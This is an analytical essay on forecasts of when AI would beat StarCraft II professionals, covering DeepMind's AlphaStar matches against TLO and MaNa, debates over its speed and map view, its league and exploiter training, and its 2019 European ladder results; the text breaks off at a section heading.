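In March 2018, Blizzard published *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* (Groot, 2018), an interview in which Vinyals described a research project and did not suggest that a match was imminent. The team planned to give a program the screen, a mouse and a keyboard, without any written rules, and let it work out how to play. They wanted to find out what kind of training would let a program learn any game with little prior knowledge, and Vinyals had expected this to be very challenging.

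AlphaStar, the program that beat the professionals, had an easier task than the one Vinyals described. It used a raw interface, so it did not have to recognize units in a picture, and it began by imitating recorded human games. A forecaster who took the March interview to describe the coming match would have been predicting a harder achievement and might reasonably have chosen a later date.

AlphaStar also improved very quickly at the end. According to The Gaming Economy's *Google AI Triumphs Over 2 Esports Pro Gamers*, it had learned the basics by November 2018 but still used rudimentary strategies. Within days it was beating the best StarCraft players on DeepMind's staff, and it beat TLO on December 12. This account appeared only after the wins, so forecasters couldn't have used it, but it suggests that even a well-informed visitor to DeepMind in early November could have underestimated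 how close AlphaStar was to beating professionals.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus users forecast when AI would beat a professional at StarCraft II in the question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*. Each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates and can revise it as news arrives, and the site combines the forecasts into a community prediction. The question had 258 forecasters, more than ten times as many as answered the StarCraft question in the 2016 survey.

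The last community median was August 8, 2019, with the middle half of the probability between January 29, 2019 and July 29, 2020. Metaculus resolved the question as January 24, 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins.

The median was 196 days late. The result came five days before the middle half of the forecast began, so the community had given slightly less than a 25 percent chance to a win by then. This was a moderate miss, since events with a probability just under a quarter should happen fairly often, and the community was much closer than Churchill or the survey. Metaculus gave the community forecast a baseline score of 22.5, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the possible dates scores zero.

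The median forecast date was about six months after the 25th percentile and almost a year before the 75th, so the forecasters thought a long delay was more likely than success coming early by the same amount. This makes sense for a project that could still run into an unexpected obstacle, especially since the earliest possible dates had already passed.

However, this comparison favors the community, because its last median incorporated whatever people had learned up to that point, whereas Brundage's forecast was two years old by the end of 2018. The final figures do not show whether the community had always expected a win in 2019 or had only recently settled on that year. Without the earlier medians, they are evidence only of how well people forecast shortly before the event, which is much easier than forecasting it from 2016 or 2017.

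The word "impressive" could also have caused disagreement, because the title alone does not define it. Someone could call any win over a professional impressive, or insist on human-like speed, a full set of races and an opponent near the top of the world rankings. Fortune (2019) reproduces a post in which TLO, one of the losing players, called AlphaStar "extremely impressive" and described how difficult it was to play against something so unlike a human.

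DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first win over TLO 43 days after it happened. During that time, Metaculus forecasters without inside knowledge were unknowingly predicting an event that had already occurred. Normally, a forecaster should move the expected date later when another month passes without a reported win. That adjustment is less justified when the only laboratory likely to succeed can keep a win secret for weeks.

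### Did it happen in 2018?

The delay changed the Metaculus answer by a few weeks, but it could change the answer to Brundage's forecast from yes to no, because his deadline was December 31, 2018.

AlphaStar's first wins, over TLO, came on December 12, according to Synced (2019). They are a doubtful basis for judging the forecasts because TLO, a professional who normally played Zerg, had to play Protoss and judged his own Protoss to be "not pro level". The wins over MaNa, which DeepMind (2019) dates to December 19, avoid this problem.

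AlphaStar beat a professional 12 days before the deadline, but the result became public 24 days after it. Whether AlphaStar met the deadline therefore depends on which date counts. Metaculus used the date of the announcement, while Korzekwa dates the first defeat of professionals to December 2018. A forecasting site has a practical reason to prefer the announcement date, because it cannot resolve a question on information that nobody outside the laboratory has.

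Brundage's wording favors judging the forecast by the date of play. Brundage predicted that an AI system would beat a professional by the end of 2018, but didn't require anyone to announce it by then. The January 2018 review also supports this reading, because Brundage wrote there that a win hadn't happened yet, "at least based on public information", which allows for the possibility that a laboratory had already won in private. On this reading the forecast came true.

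Brundage mentions in his review that the forecast had become a bet, and links to a Twitter post by a user called ArtirKel, presumably the other party. The post's identification number encodes the time of posting, which was January 4, 2017, so Brundage must have made the forecast by about then. The review does not give the terms or the stakes, which may have been money, and it is unclear whether the two ever settled the bet.

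If Brundage had bet on the AI and the bet had been settled on New Year's Day 2019, both sides would have agreed that no program had beaten a professional, and Brundage would have paid. Three weeks later they would have learned that AlphaStar had done it before Christmas, and they would have had to decide whether to return the money. They could have avoided the problem by agreeing in advance whether the match date or the announcement date counted, and by waiting a few months before paying. The choice of date matters less for scoring the forecast, because a prediction of 50 percent earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no.

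## AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar beat both TLO and MaNa five games to none. Whether it beat a professional before the end of 2018 depends only on the dates of the matches, but people argued for much longer about how it won. AlphaStar could issue precise commands in battle at a rate neither player could match, and it could see every visible part of the map at once. DeepMind removed the second advantage for a live game on January 24, 2019, and MaNa won. Anyone using the matches to judge a forecast had to decide how much of AlphaStar's success came from good strategy and how much from fast, accurate clicking.

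### How DeepMind built the first AlphaStar

AlphaStar was a neural network that received game data through the raw interface and issued commands to its units. DeepMind first trained it to imitate anonymous human games that Blizzard had released. This stage lasted three days, according to notes the pseudonymous writer gwern took during the January broadcast. The program then beat StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95 percent of games. That opponent plays at about the level of the gold league, the third lowest of the ladder's seven, so the program was still far from professional level.

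DeepMind then had copies of this program play one another in what it called the AlphaStar league. Each copy, or agent, learned from its results by reinforcement learning. Periodically, DeepMind froze an agent, so that it stopped learning but stayed in the league as an opponent, and started a new agent from a copy of it. The newer agents had to keep beating old strategies while they looked for better ones, which made it harder for them to cycle through the same strategies.

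The agents also had different goals. One agent, an early form of exploiter, might train to beat a single rival, while another had to beat a range of opponents and also build a lot of a particular unit. This variety mattered because an agent learns to handle only the tactics it faces. Early in training, agents in the league favored risky surprise attacks, such as a rush with Dark Templars, which are invisible fighters. Later, they dropped these attacks for slower strategies, such as building more workers than usual.

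The league ran for 14 days, and each agent used 16 TPUs, Google's specialized chips for neural networks. Thousands of games ran in parallel, so an agent could play up to 200 years of StarCraft in that time. Korzekwa quotes the team's estimate that this is about 10 million ten-minute games, although not every agent played that many. By comparison, a professional who practices eight hours a day, six days a week, for ten years accumulates less than three years of playing time.

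DeepMind drew its agents for the matches from a Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that it calculated would be hardest to exploit. It did not rely on its strongest agent because, in a game with a rock-paper-scissors structure, that agent may still lose badly to one particular strategy. In rock-paper-scissors itself, the Nash distribution is equal parts rock, paper and scissors. DeepMind used each agent only once, so TLO and MaNa faced a new opponent in every game.

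The AlphaStar agents that played MaNa had trained for a week longer than those that played TLO, and beat them in 94 percent of their training games. Under Blizzard's rating formula, a 94 percent chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 880 points, more than the 812 points that separated MaNa from the champion Serral in 2024. AlphaStar clearly improved a great deal between the two matches, although results between programs do not translate exactly into results against people.

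### The ten games in December

All the games used one map, Catalyst LE, and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to play only Protoss, both to save training time and to reduce noise in its internal results. DeepMind still described the matches as played under professional conditions and "without any game restrictions".

The Escapist objected to that description because players normally have to be ready for any of seven maps and the three races allow six match-ups, while AlphaStar needed to know only one map and one match-up. Vinyals later said that the agents had accidentally played on other maps in internal tests and were still strong, though weaker than on Catalyst. The choice of map therefore seems less important than the choice of race, since the agents had no training against Terran or Zerg.

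The Escapist also objected to the use of a different agent in each game. A professional series lasts several games partly so that the players can study each other and adapt. TLO and MaNa could spot a weakness in one agent and never get the chance to exploit it. This hardly matters for a forecast that AI would beat a professional once, but it matters much more for a claim that AlphaStar was the better player, because adapting to an opponent is part of a professional's skill.

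TLO was the weaker test because he normally plays Zerg rather than Protoss, though he placed himself in the top 1 percent of Protoss players, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. AlphaStar won the games in quite different ways. In the first, it survived TLO's raids on its workers, then won with an early attack from a single base. It won the second with Carriers, which are large, expensive warships. In the third, it built huge numbers of Disruptors, units that fire a slow but very destructive ball of energy. TLO said that the program took well-known strategies and turned them on their heads.

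MaNa specialized in Protoss, the race he played against AlphaStar. He was not a world champion, but CDRinfo's *DeepMind AI Beats Professional StarCraft II Players* (2019) ranks him 13th in the world at the time and TLO 44th, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

Irpan (2019) noticed that AlphaStar kept building workers past the point where most players stop, even though this delayed its second base. He thought the habit was not entirely new but that AlphaStar took it further than human players had. The extra workers brought in little more income but served as spares when the opponent killed some. MaNa tried the same approach in his live game and thought it worked well.

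The other habit was to build large numbers of Stalkers, basic Protoss units that shoot from a distance and can "blink", or teleport a short way. Players usually stop building so many once the opponent has Immortals, heavier units that beat Stalkers in an ordinary fight. In the fourth game, AlphaStar used Stalkers against MaNa's Immortals. It split the Stalkers into three groups, attacked from several sides, and blinked wounded ones out of range before they died. It gradually destroyed all of MaNa's Immortals.

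The commentators said that no human could control three groups like this at once. MaNa said after the match that no human opponent would control Stalkers so well, according to The Verge's *DeepMind’s AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*. Viewers who suspected that AlphaStar was winning through speed usually pointed to this game.

### MaNa's win in the live game

For the broadcast, DeepMind prepared a new version of AlphaStar with a camera restriction. It still used the raw interface but now had to spend actions on moving its view. DeepMind trained it for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December.

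AlphaStar started well, but MaNa then loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and used it to harass AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend, and MaNa flew the transport out of sight. When he came back, so did AlphaStar's army. The army spent several minutes walking back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build the army he wanted. AlphaStar built more Oracles, which can't attack aircraft, although a single Phoenix, a fighter that can, would probably have ended the harassment.

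MaNa then attacked with everything he had and won. During this final attack, gwern noticed a group of AlphaStar's units go past without doing anything.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. AlphaStar may have struggled with the camera, it may not have trained for long enough, or all the agents may have had weaknesses like this one, which MaNa needed a few games to discover. Korzekwa thinks the first two were the main causes. The live version was worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect of a program that could no longer see both sides at once. It also had only as much training as the agents that played TLO, which were much weaker than those MaNa faced in December.

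DeepMind's figures make the camera a less convincing explanation. On its internal leaderboard, an agent with the camera restriction was almost as strong as one without it, and both exceeded 7,000 MMR. But the leaderboard rated agents by their games against each other, so if none had learned to harass with a Warp Prism, a poor response to that tactic would not have lowered any agent's rating. A later experiment by Vinyals and colleagues found a larger effect. Of two agents trained only by imitation, the one with the camera restriction beat the built-in Elite opponent in 87 percent of games and the one without it in 96 percent, so the restricted agent lost about three times as often.

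The third explanation is hard to test, because MaNa never got to try the same trick on the December agents. Korzekwa points out that similar flaws appeared when DeepMind later put AlphaStar on the public ladder, so more training may not have been enough to remove them. MaNa also found this weakness in only one game, and top professionals do not keep making the same obvious mistake throughout a game.

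### Average speed and bursts

AlphaStar looks slower than both opponents on DeepMind's figures for average speed, which were 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed, which would not be unusually fast for a person.

TLO's APM figure is nearly useless for this comparison because his rapid-fire hotkeys and his way of assigning units to groups inflated it, as DeepMind explained in a note added five days after the broadcast. Rapid-fire hotkeys let a player hold down a key to repeat a command, and Korzekwa notes that with modified settings this can produce more than 100 repeats a second, or 6,000 APM. MaNa's 390 APM is a better guide to professional speed, but it also includes many commands that had no effect on the game.

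An average over a whole game also hides when the commands came. StarCraft has long quiet stretches and a few battles that decide the result, so a program can be slow for most of the game and extremely fast when it matters. Peak APM measures the fastest stretch within a game, and it depends heavily on the length of that stretch. If a player issues n commands in w seconds, the rate is

APM = 60n / w

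DeepMind limited AlphaStar's bursts of actions. Irpan gives the caps as 600 APM over any 5 seconds (50 commands), 400 over 15 seconds (100 commands) and 300 over 60 seconds (300 commands). But AlphaStar could use its 50 commands at any point within the five seconds, so it could issue 25 in one second, a rate of 1,500 APM, and still be well within the cap. Viewers saw the on-screen counter reach 900 and sometimes 1,500 during battles. The game's counter counts some actions more than once, so the true rates were probably somewhat lower.

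Vinyals said the caps came from statistics on human players, but human bursts and AlphaStar's bursts consisted of different kinds of actions. Effective APM is meant to correct for this difference, and DeepMind acknowledged in its note that AlphaStar's effective APM was sometimes higher than either player's.

Korzekwa tried to measure the difference by reviewing recordings of the five December games against MaNa and 15 tournament games between professionals, including players known for their speed. For each game, Korzekwa noted the fastest five-second stretches and whether the player was mainly fighting at the time.

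The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside battle. In battle, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. A few were higher, but these included repeated clicks or commands to train new units. Korzekwa was not confident that any player had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without such inputs. One player won a game in which their highest recorded combat peak was 215.

AlphaStar showed the reverse pattern, acting fastest in battle. Its lowest peak speed across its wins over MaNa was just under 500.

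| Measure | AlphaStar | Human players | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average APM in the December matches | 277 | MaNa 390, TLO 678 | DeepMind |
| Average APM in game 2 against MaNa | 180 | MaNa 270 | Korzekwa |
| Fastest five seconds of game 2 | 495 | MaNa 615 | Korzekwa |
| Five-second peaks in battle | Over 400 in 14 cases, over 500 in 6 | Mostly 200–350 | Korzekwa |

These measurements are rough. Korzekwa is not an expert player and had to judge by eye whether a stretch of play counted as combat. The software also placed some events a few seconds away from where they happened, which is a serious problem with five-second windows. The sample of professionals was small and came from suggestions by Reddit users. But AlphaStar's advantage in battle is large enough that these errors probably don't explain it.

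### The deciding battle of game 2

The second game against MaNa shows why raw APM figures are misleading. MaNa reached 615 APM in his fastest five seconds, or about 51 commands, while AlphaStar reached 495 APM in its fastest five, or about 41 commands, so MaNa was faster by this measure.

MaNa's burst came near the start of the game, when there was little to do. He was using hotkeys to switch between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. Professionals often do this to warm up their fingers or keep an eye on two things at once. The game would probably have gone the same way if he had done nothing in those five seconds.

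AlphaStar's burst came near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base while keeping its units together and out of vulnerable positions. It concentrated its fire on MaNa's weakest units and used a special ability to lift others off the ground so they could not fight. Once most of his army was gone, it attacked his workers with some of its units. It also issued a few commands to keep production going at its own base.

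In those five seconds, AlphaStar issued about eight commands a second, most of which had to go to the right unit at the right moment. A professional at the usual combat peak of 200 to 350 APM would have issued between 17 and 29 commands in the same time. AlphaStar therefore had at least a dozen more chances to save a damaged unit or pick a better target when those chances mattered most.

### Precision and the view of the map

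Even at equal speed, AlphaStar's commands would have been better than a person's. A human player has to find a unit on a crowded screen and click on it before it moves. AlphaStar specified the unit and the target directly, so it could not misclick. The raw interface also gave it the exact health of every visible unit, which Irpan thinks made it easier to fire just enough shots to kill one target before moving to the next.

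Some of AlphaStar's commands weren't useful, so its effective APM was also lower than its raw APM. Vinyals said it had picked up some human habits from the games it imitated, such as repeatedly ordering a unit to move to the same place. This narrows the gap a little, but Korzekwa found none of this repetition in the APM peaks during battles, where it would have mattered most.

The raw interface also weakened one of MaNa's strategies. In one game he built Dark Templars, cloaked units that appear only as a faint shimmer, which players can easily miss, unless the opponent has a unit that reveals them. AlphaStar's list contained an entry for each cloaked unit in range, and Irpan describes it starting to build Observers, which reveal cloaked units, as soon as the Dark Templars came near.

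The effect of the whole-map view is harder to estimate. DeepMind argued that it gave AlphaStar little advantage, because the program shifted its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did. The Escapist replied that this is more like moving your eyes across a giant screen than moving the camera. To look at another battle, a human player has to leave the current one, find their bearings and then return, while AlphaStar could see both at once. Its control of three groups of Stalkers in game 4 would have been much harder if it had needed to move a camera, even with the same number of commands.

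Soon after the broadcast, Korzekwa also informally surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an online group, and received 20 usable responses. Respondents rated peak APM and control of the camera as the two most important reasons for AlphaStar's wins over MaNa, and the choice of map and professional as the least important. The respondents were few and had only moderate knowledge of StarCraft, so their answers are better evidence of how people saw the matches than of why AlphaStar won.

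Irpan thinks that DeepMind's presentation caused much of the anger. DeepMind told viewers that AlphaStar played within human limits, and they took this to mean it would do nothing a person couldn't. DeepMind's statements about average APM were true, but the Stalker battle broke what Irpan calls an "implicit contract". If DeepMind had said from the start that AlphaStar would use thousands of APM, Irpan suspects that few people would have complained.

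### Fast hands or fast decisions

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the raw interface. Its main evidence was that the agent with the camera restriction was nearly as strong in internal tests. This comparison provides some evidence about the effect of the interface, but none about the effect of faster clicking, because both agents could issue commands in rapid bursts.

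Some of AlphaStar's defenders made the better argument that MaNa was slower in battle because he had to work out what to do, since his fingers could manage over 600 actions per minute. A professional beats an amateur largely by recognizing the right move sooner, and AlphaStar beat professionals in the same way. Similarly, a chess program would easily beat a person at speed chess, and nobody would attribute the loss to slow hands.

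This is partly right, but some commands are harder to carry out than others. MaNa reached 615 APM by switching between groups with hotkeys. Korzekwa also examined a ten-second stretch in which Serral averaged 600 APM, or 100 commands, about a third of them from holding down a key. Neither example shows that a person can click accurately on a different moving unit eight times a second. The low human figures in battle could come from slow decisions, slow aim or both, and the recordings don't show which.

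The record of earlier programs is stronger evidence that decisions matter. StarCraft bots had long used thousands or tens of thousands of APM, and many could see the whole map, but Vinyals and colleagues write that none had beaten even strong casual players. In 2017, for example, Song Byung-gu easily beat a bot that reached 19,000 APM.

Irpan similarly argues that in micro itself, fast commands don't help if the decisions behind them are wrong. A player controlling Stalkers has to decide repeatedly whether to advance or retreat, based on which units are nearby, who has the better position and where the rest of the enemy army might be. AlphaStar usually made these decisions well.

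However, the failure of the earlier bots shows only that speed was not sufficient, not that AlphaStar could have won without it. Good decisions and superhuman bursts of speed may both have been necessary. They seem to have been in the fourth game, because fighting Immortals with Stalkers would have been a bad decision at human speed.

The most direct test is to slow AlphaStar down, which Vinyals and colleagues did with a later version. That version's standard limit was stricter, at 22 distinct actions per five seconds. They trained agents under different limits and rated them on a scale like the one used in chess, where a larger gap between two players' ratings means a more predictable result. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

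| Speed limit | Rating |
|---|---:|
| 10% of the standard limit | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| Standard limit | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving AlphaStar's limit from 22 actions every five seconds to 11 made almost no difference to how well it played. At a quarter of the limit, its rating fell by 121 points, which would give the standard agent about a two-in-three chance of beating it. At a tenth, its rating fell by 395 points, which would raise that chance to about 91 percent.

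More surprisingly, agents with higher limits did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training perfecting micro instead of learning a variety of strategies. This fits what MaNa saw in December. He thought AlphaStar's unit control was its greatest strength and its reluctance to move on to more advanced units its greatest weakness. He also thought the games had contained few crucial decisions and that AlphaStar had won through the speed and accuracy of its control.

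The experiment weakens the claim that AlphaStar was only a fast clicker, but it does not settle how much speed mattered in the December matches. All the opponents were programs, so it provides no direct evidence about games against people. The slower agents had also trained at the slower speed, whereas the agents that beat MaNa had learned strategies that relied on bursts of rapid actions. If DeepMind had suddenly halved the speed of the agents that beat MaNa, building armies mostly of Stalkers might have become a serious mistake.

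Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed. That seems right for the games against MaNa. AlphaStar played far better than any earlier program, and if limited to ordinary human speed, it would probably still have beaten most human players. It is much more doubtful that it would have beaten MaNa five times in a row at that speed. DeepMind's claim that speed did not explain the result went beyond its evidence.

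### Reactions from people who had expected a longer wait

Churchill had estimated in 2017 that a win over a professional was five to ten years away. He told The Verge that AlphaStar's strength was a significant accomplishment and came at least a year before the most optimistic guesses he had heard from AI researchers (*DeepMind's AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*). He wouldn't say whether it was a technical leap, because DeepMind had not yet published a paper.

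His remark is good evidence of what people working on StarCraft programs expected, but not everyone shared that expectation. Brundage had given even odds of a win by the end of 2018, and the last Metaculus median was only about six months too late. The people who knew the existing bots best seem to have been more surprised than people who paid attention to DeepMind's resources and its record with Go.

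Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The Verge that the win had been only a matter of time. But he did not think AlphaStar had mastered StarCraft II. He considered its play brittle, and thought the live game showed that it failed when a person pushed it into an unfamiliar situation.

Irpan was surprised by how strong AlphaStar was, though not that DeepMind had made progress, since it had talked about its StarCraft work for years. DeepMind had taken steps to hide its progress. MaNa recalled that when he and TLO arrived at its offices in their team's clothes, the staff gave them DeepMind hoodies so that nobody would guess why they were there.

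Most viewers were more impressed by the win over MaNa than by the one over TLO, who wasn't playing his usual race. The TLO win impressed gwern more because it showed that the method worked at all. Beating a somewhat better player, in gwern's view, then mainly required more computing. Gwern also thought that people exaggerate the differences between strong human players and underestimate how hard it is to get a program to that level.

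The extra week of training supports this argument, since it produced agents that nearly always beat their predecessors. But if AlphaStar had needed only more training, it should soon have passed the world's best players too. In October 2019, Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that a later version, playing on the public ladder under tighter speed limits, had beaten all but the very best human players. AlphaStar had beaten a professional sooner than Churchill expected, but a forecast about the world's best players was still unresolved nine months later.

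Korzekwa asked survey respondents whether they had expected a program as good as AlphaStar by early 2019. Eight said they had expected it at about that time, seven later and one earlier, while four had no expectation. The average expectation, weighted by respondents' knowledge of StarCraft and AI, was nine months later than the announcement. But they answered after seeing the result, and people often remember their expectations as more accurate than they were. Korzekwa also doubts that the questions were precise enough to support strong conclusions.

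The respondents also estimated how long it would take for a program to be clearly better than the best humans while seeing only the screen and playing at human speed. Their median answer was two years, or early 2021. The average, weighted by expertise, was a little under four years, because two people expected it to take much longer.

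## AlphaStar on the public ladder

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind put a new version of AlphaStar on StarCraft II's European ladder, where it played people anonymously. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races, under tighter limits on its speed and view than in the matches against TLO and MaNa. But it lost about a third of its final games, and Scientific American reported that it could not beat the world's best player. The ladder test addressed many of the complaints about the January broadcast but did not settle the forecasts about the best human players.

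### What DeepMind changed

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to Protoss, but now it trained one neural network for each race, and each network could play against all three. The ladder's matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps, as it does for human players.

AlphaStar played on only four of the ladder's seven maps. Blizzard had changed the set a few weeks before the test, and Vinyals and colleagues used the four maps that had stayed in it instead of retraining AlphaStar on the new ones. The ladder also lets people narrow their choice to four maps, so this gave AlphaStar no special privilege. But Churchill, who reviewed the AlphaStar paper, pointed out in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that people can adapt to a new map much more quickly than AlphaStar could.

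The new version also had a camera restriction, like the version that lost the live game to MaNa. AlphaStar got less information about enemy units outside its current view and could not place buildings there.

AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The earlier agents could issue 50 commands in five seconds. But one of AlphaStar's actions could include selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target, which DeepMind explains the game's own counter may record as three actions, so the on-screen figure could reach 792 APM. Korzekwa had found that professionals mostly peak at 200 to 350 APM in battle. AlphaStar's limit is within that range by DeepMind's count, but could be more than twice the top of it by the game's count.

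In the ladder games, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute when playing Protoss, against 165 for human players, but its highest recorded rate was 587, against 1,814 for the humans. The results for Terran and Zerg were similar, with AlphaStar slightly faster on average and much slower at its peak. These figures look like a big improvement on December, when AlphaStar was slow on average and very fast in battle, but they do not separate battles from the rest of the game, so they don't show who was faster in battle.

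AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. It also set the wait before its next observation in advance, and this wait averaged 370 milliseconds. If something happened halfway through an average wait, AlphaStar would respond about 295 milliseconds later.

TLO advised DeepMind on these limits and approved them. He thought AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer beyond what a person could theoretically achieve, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. His opinion is informed but not independent, since he had joined the project and co-wrote the paper.

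### What stayed unlike human play

AlphaStar still used the raw interface instead of a screen and mouse, so it did not meet the video condition in the 2016 survey.

AlphaStar still could not misclick, but its aim had limited precision because it chose locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals put this precision at about half the size of a medium unit. According to the paper, the grid made AlphaStar less accurate than people at targeting locations inside the camera view and more accurate outside it.

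Vinyals also told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view. According to the paper, this limit applied only to certain actions, such as placing buildings. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, while people have to assign units to groups in advance. Vinyals and colleagues believe it made little use of these abilities, because it had learned its habits from human games.

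Some players disagreed that AlphaStar's play looked human. Scientific American reported that they saw actions in recordings of suspected accounts that would be extremely difficult, or perhaps impossible, for a person. AlphaStar's advantages were probably much smaller than in December, but they had not disappeared.

### How exploiter agents work

The more important change was in training. Self-play leaves blind spots, which DeepMind illustrates with three units that beat one another in a circle: the flying Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal.

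Suppose an agent has learned from human games to use three types of unit, including Stalkers and Void Rays, but improves most easily with Stalkers. It wins more by building them, so it gradually stops building Void Rays. Its opponent is a copy of itself and stops building them too, so the agent no longer practices against Void Rays. A person who then attacks with them may win easily. Nothing in training would have revealed the problem, because the agent wins about half its games against itself whether or not it has a blind spot.

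Practice against older versions does little to prepare an agent for strategies that no version has used well, and DeepMind found that such practice was not enough to produce strong agents.

To address this, DeepMind trained some agents as practice partners. Its new league had twelve learning agents, four for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The nine exploiters were there to improve the three main agents, the only ones that went on to play people. All twelve started from networks trained on human games, and after 44 days the league had produced almost 900 frozen copies.

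A main agent has to beat everyone. It played 35 percent of its games against the current main agents and 50 percent against frozen copies from the whole league. The remaining 15 percent were against old main agents it had forgotten how to beat and saved main exploiters, or more self-play if there were none that troubled it. When choosing among frozen copies, the system favored those that the agent found difficult. The probability of choosing opponent B was

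P(B) = (1 − w_B)^p / Σ_C (1 − w_C)^p

Here w_B is the agent's chance of beating B, the sum covers all possible opponents, and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the system favors the hardest ones. Suppose p = 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. It would play them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of these games. If every opponent were equally likely to be chosen, an agent with hundreds of possible opponents could keep losing to one rare trick and still have an excellent average record. With this formula, the agent keeps facing the opponent that uses the trick until it learns a defense.

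A main exploiter trains to beat the current main agents by any strategy, even a reckless attack that would fail against all other opponents. If it wins less than 20 percent of the time, it plays about half its games against older, easier versions of them. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reaches its time limit, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the network trained only to imitate people. The main agents can then train against the saved copy while the exploiter trains to find another weakness.

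A league exploiter is trained to find a strategy that beats every frozen agent in the league, such as a kind of attack that the main agents and main exploiters might all have neglected. The system saves a copy of the exploiter when it beats all the frozen agents more than 70 percent of the time, or when it reaches a time limit. It then resets the exploiter with a probability of 25 percent.

TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a possible result of this training. StarCraft players often build a wall at the entrance to their base and leave a small gap. AlphaStar had closed the gap with a single unit. Vinyals credited reinforcement learning, and especially the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably have slipped through any hole in the wall.

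### Did exploiters make AlphaStar robust?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the method by training leagues with and without each type of exploiter. To save computing power, they used only Protoss, one map and a shorter training run. Main agents trained without exploiters were rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points is more than twice what AlphaStar lost in a similar test when its speed limit was cut to a quarter of the standard.

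The test opponents included agents trained to follow unusual strategies, such as building flying units early, so the ratings partly reflect how well AlphaStar handled unexpected play. But the opponents also included league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favored agents that had trained against similar exploiters.

A good rating can hide a weakness against particular opponents. Agents that trained only by self-play had a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also played past versions. But against the past version they found hardest to beat, the self-play agents won 46 percent of games on average, compared with 71 percent for the others.

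Even with exploiters, AlphaStar still depended on human games for its basic knowledge of how to play. An agent trained without any human data was rated 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent, though more training might have helped.

During the full 44-day run, the main agents beat a growing share of 17 strategies that the team had kept out of training. The main exploiters became less successful against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming robust.

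*TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training for StarCraft II, interprets the exploiters' decline less favorably. If the main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents, much of the computing used to train them was wasted. Its own league had one main agent and eight exploiters of a different design, and those exploiters remained competitive throughout 57 days of training. An exploiter's failure to find a weakness is good evidence of robustness only if the exploiter is good at searching. Human players found weaknesses on the ladder, so DeepMind's exploiters had evidently missed some.

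### The test on the European server

In July 2019, Blizzard let European players opt in to matches against AlphaStar, and most did. They didn't know which games were against it, so they could not prepare. AlphaStar had no information about who its opponents were.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. The first version had only imitated human games. The second, after 27 days of league training, ranked in the top 0.5 percent of players. DeepMind ended the second test early, while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had noticed three accounts that had all played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

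DeepMind spread the games of the final version, which had trained for 44 days, over several accounts. It then calculated the ratings itself, using Blizzard's formula for the chance of winning. To check the method, it applied the same calculation to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, compared with his official average of 6,336.

The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. The last column below shows its approximate position among the 90,000 or so ranked players on the European server, calculated from its percentile.

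| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | MMR | Ranked above | Approximate position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 63rd |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 126th |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 216th |

Some reports put AlphaStar above 99.8 percent of players and others put it in the top 0.15 percent, but both figures come from the same 90 games. The first is the lowest of these three percentiles, for Zerg, rounded to 99.8. The second comes from their average, which is 99.85.

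Smithsonian magazine went further and wrote that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8 percent of online players, but a higher rank doesn't guarantee a win. The percentages also cover only players in Europe who had played enough to be placed in a league. Many of those players are casual, so a program can rank above 99.8 percent of them and still be far from the best.

With 18 wins in only 30 games, the margin of error on the rating is roughly 260 points either way, even if Blizzard's formula is exactly right. The 213-point gap between Terran and Zerg could easily be due to chance. The 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

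AlphaStar's Protoss was therefore about as strong as TLO playing normally on the ladder, and its Zerg was noticeably weaker. The champion Serral had a rating of 7,119 in 2024. Ratings from different years are not strictly comparable, but if they were, AlphaStar's Protoss would have about a 7 percent chance of beating him in a single game, and its Zerg about 1 percent.

### Weaknesses that players found

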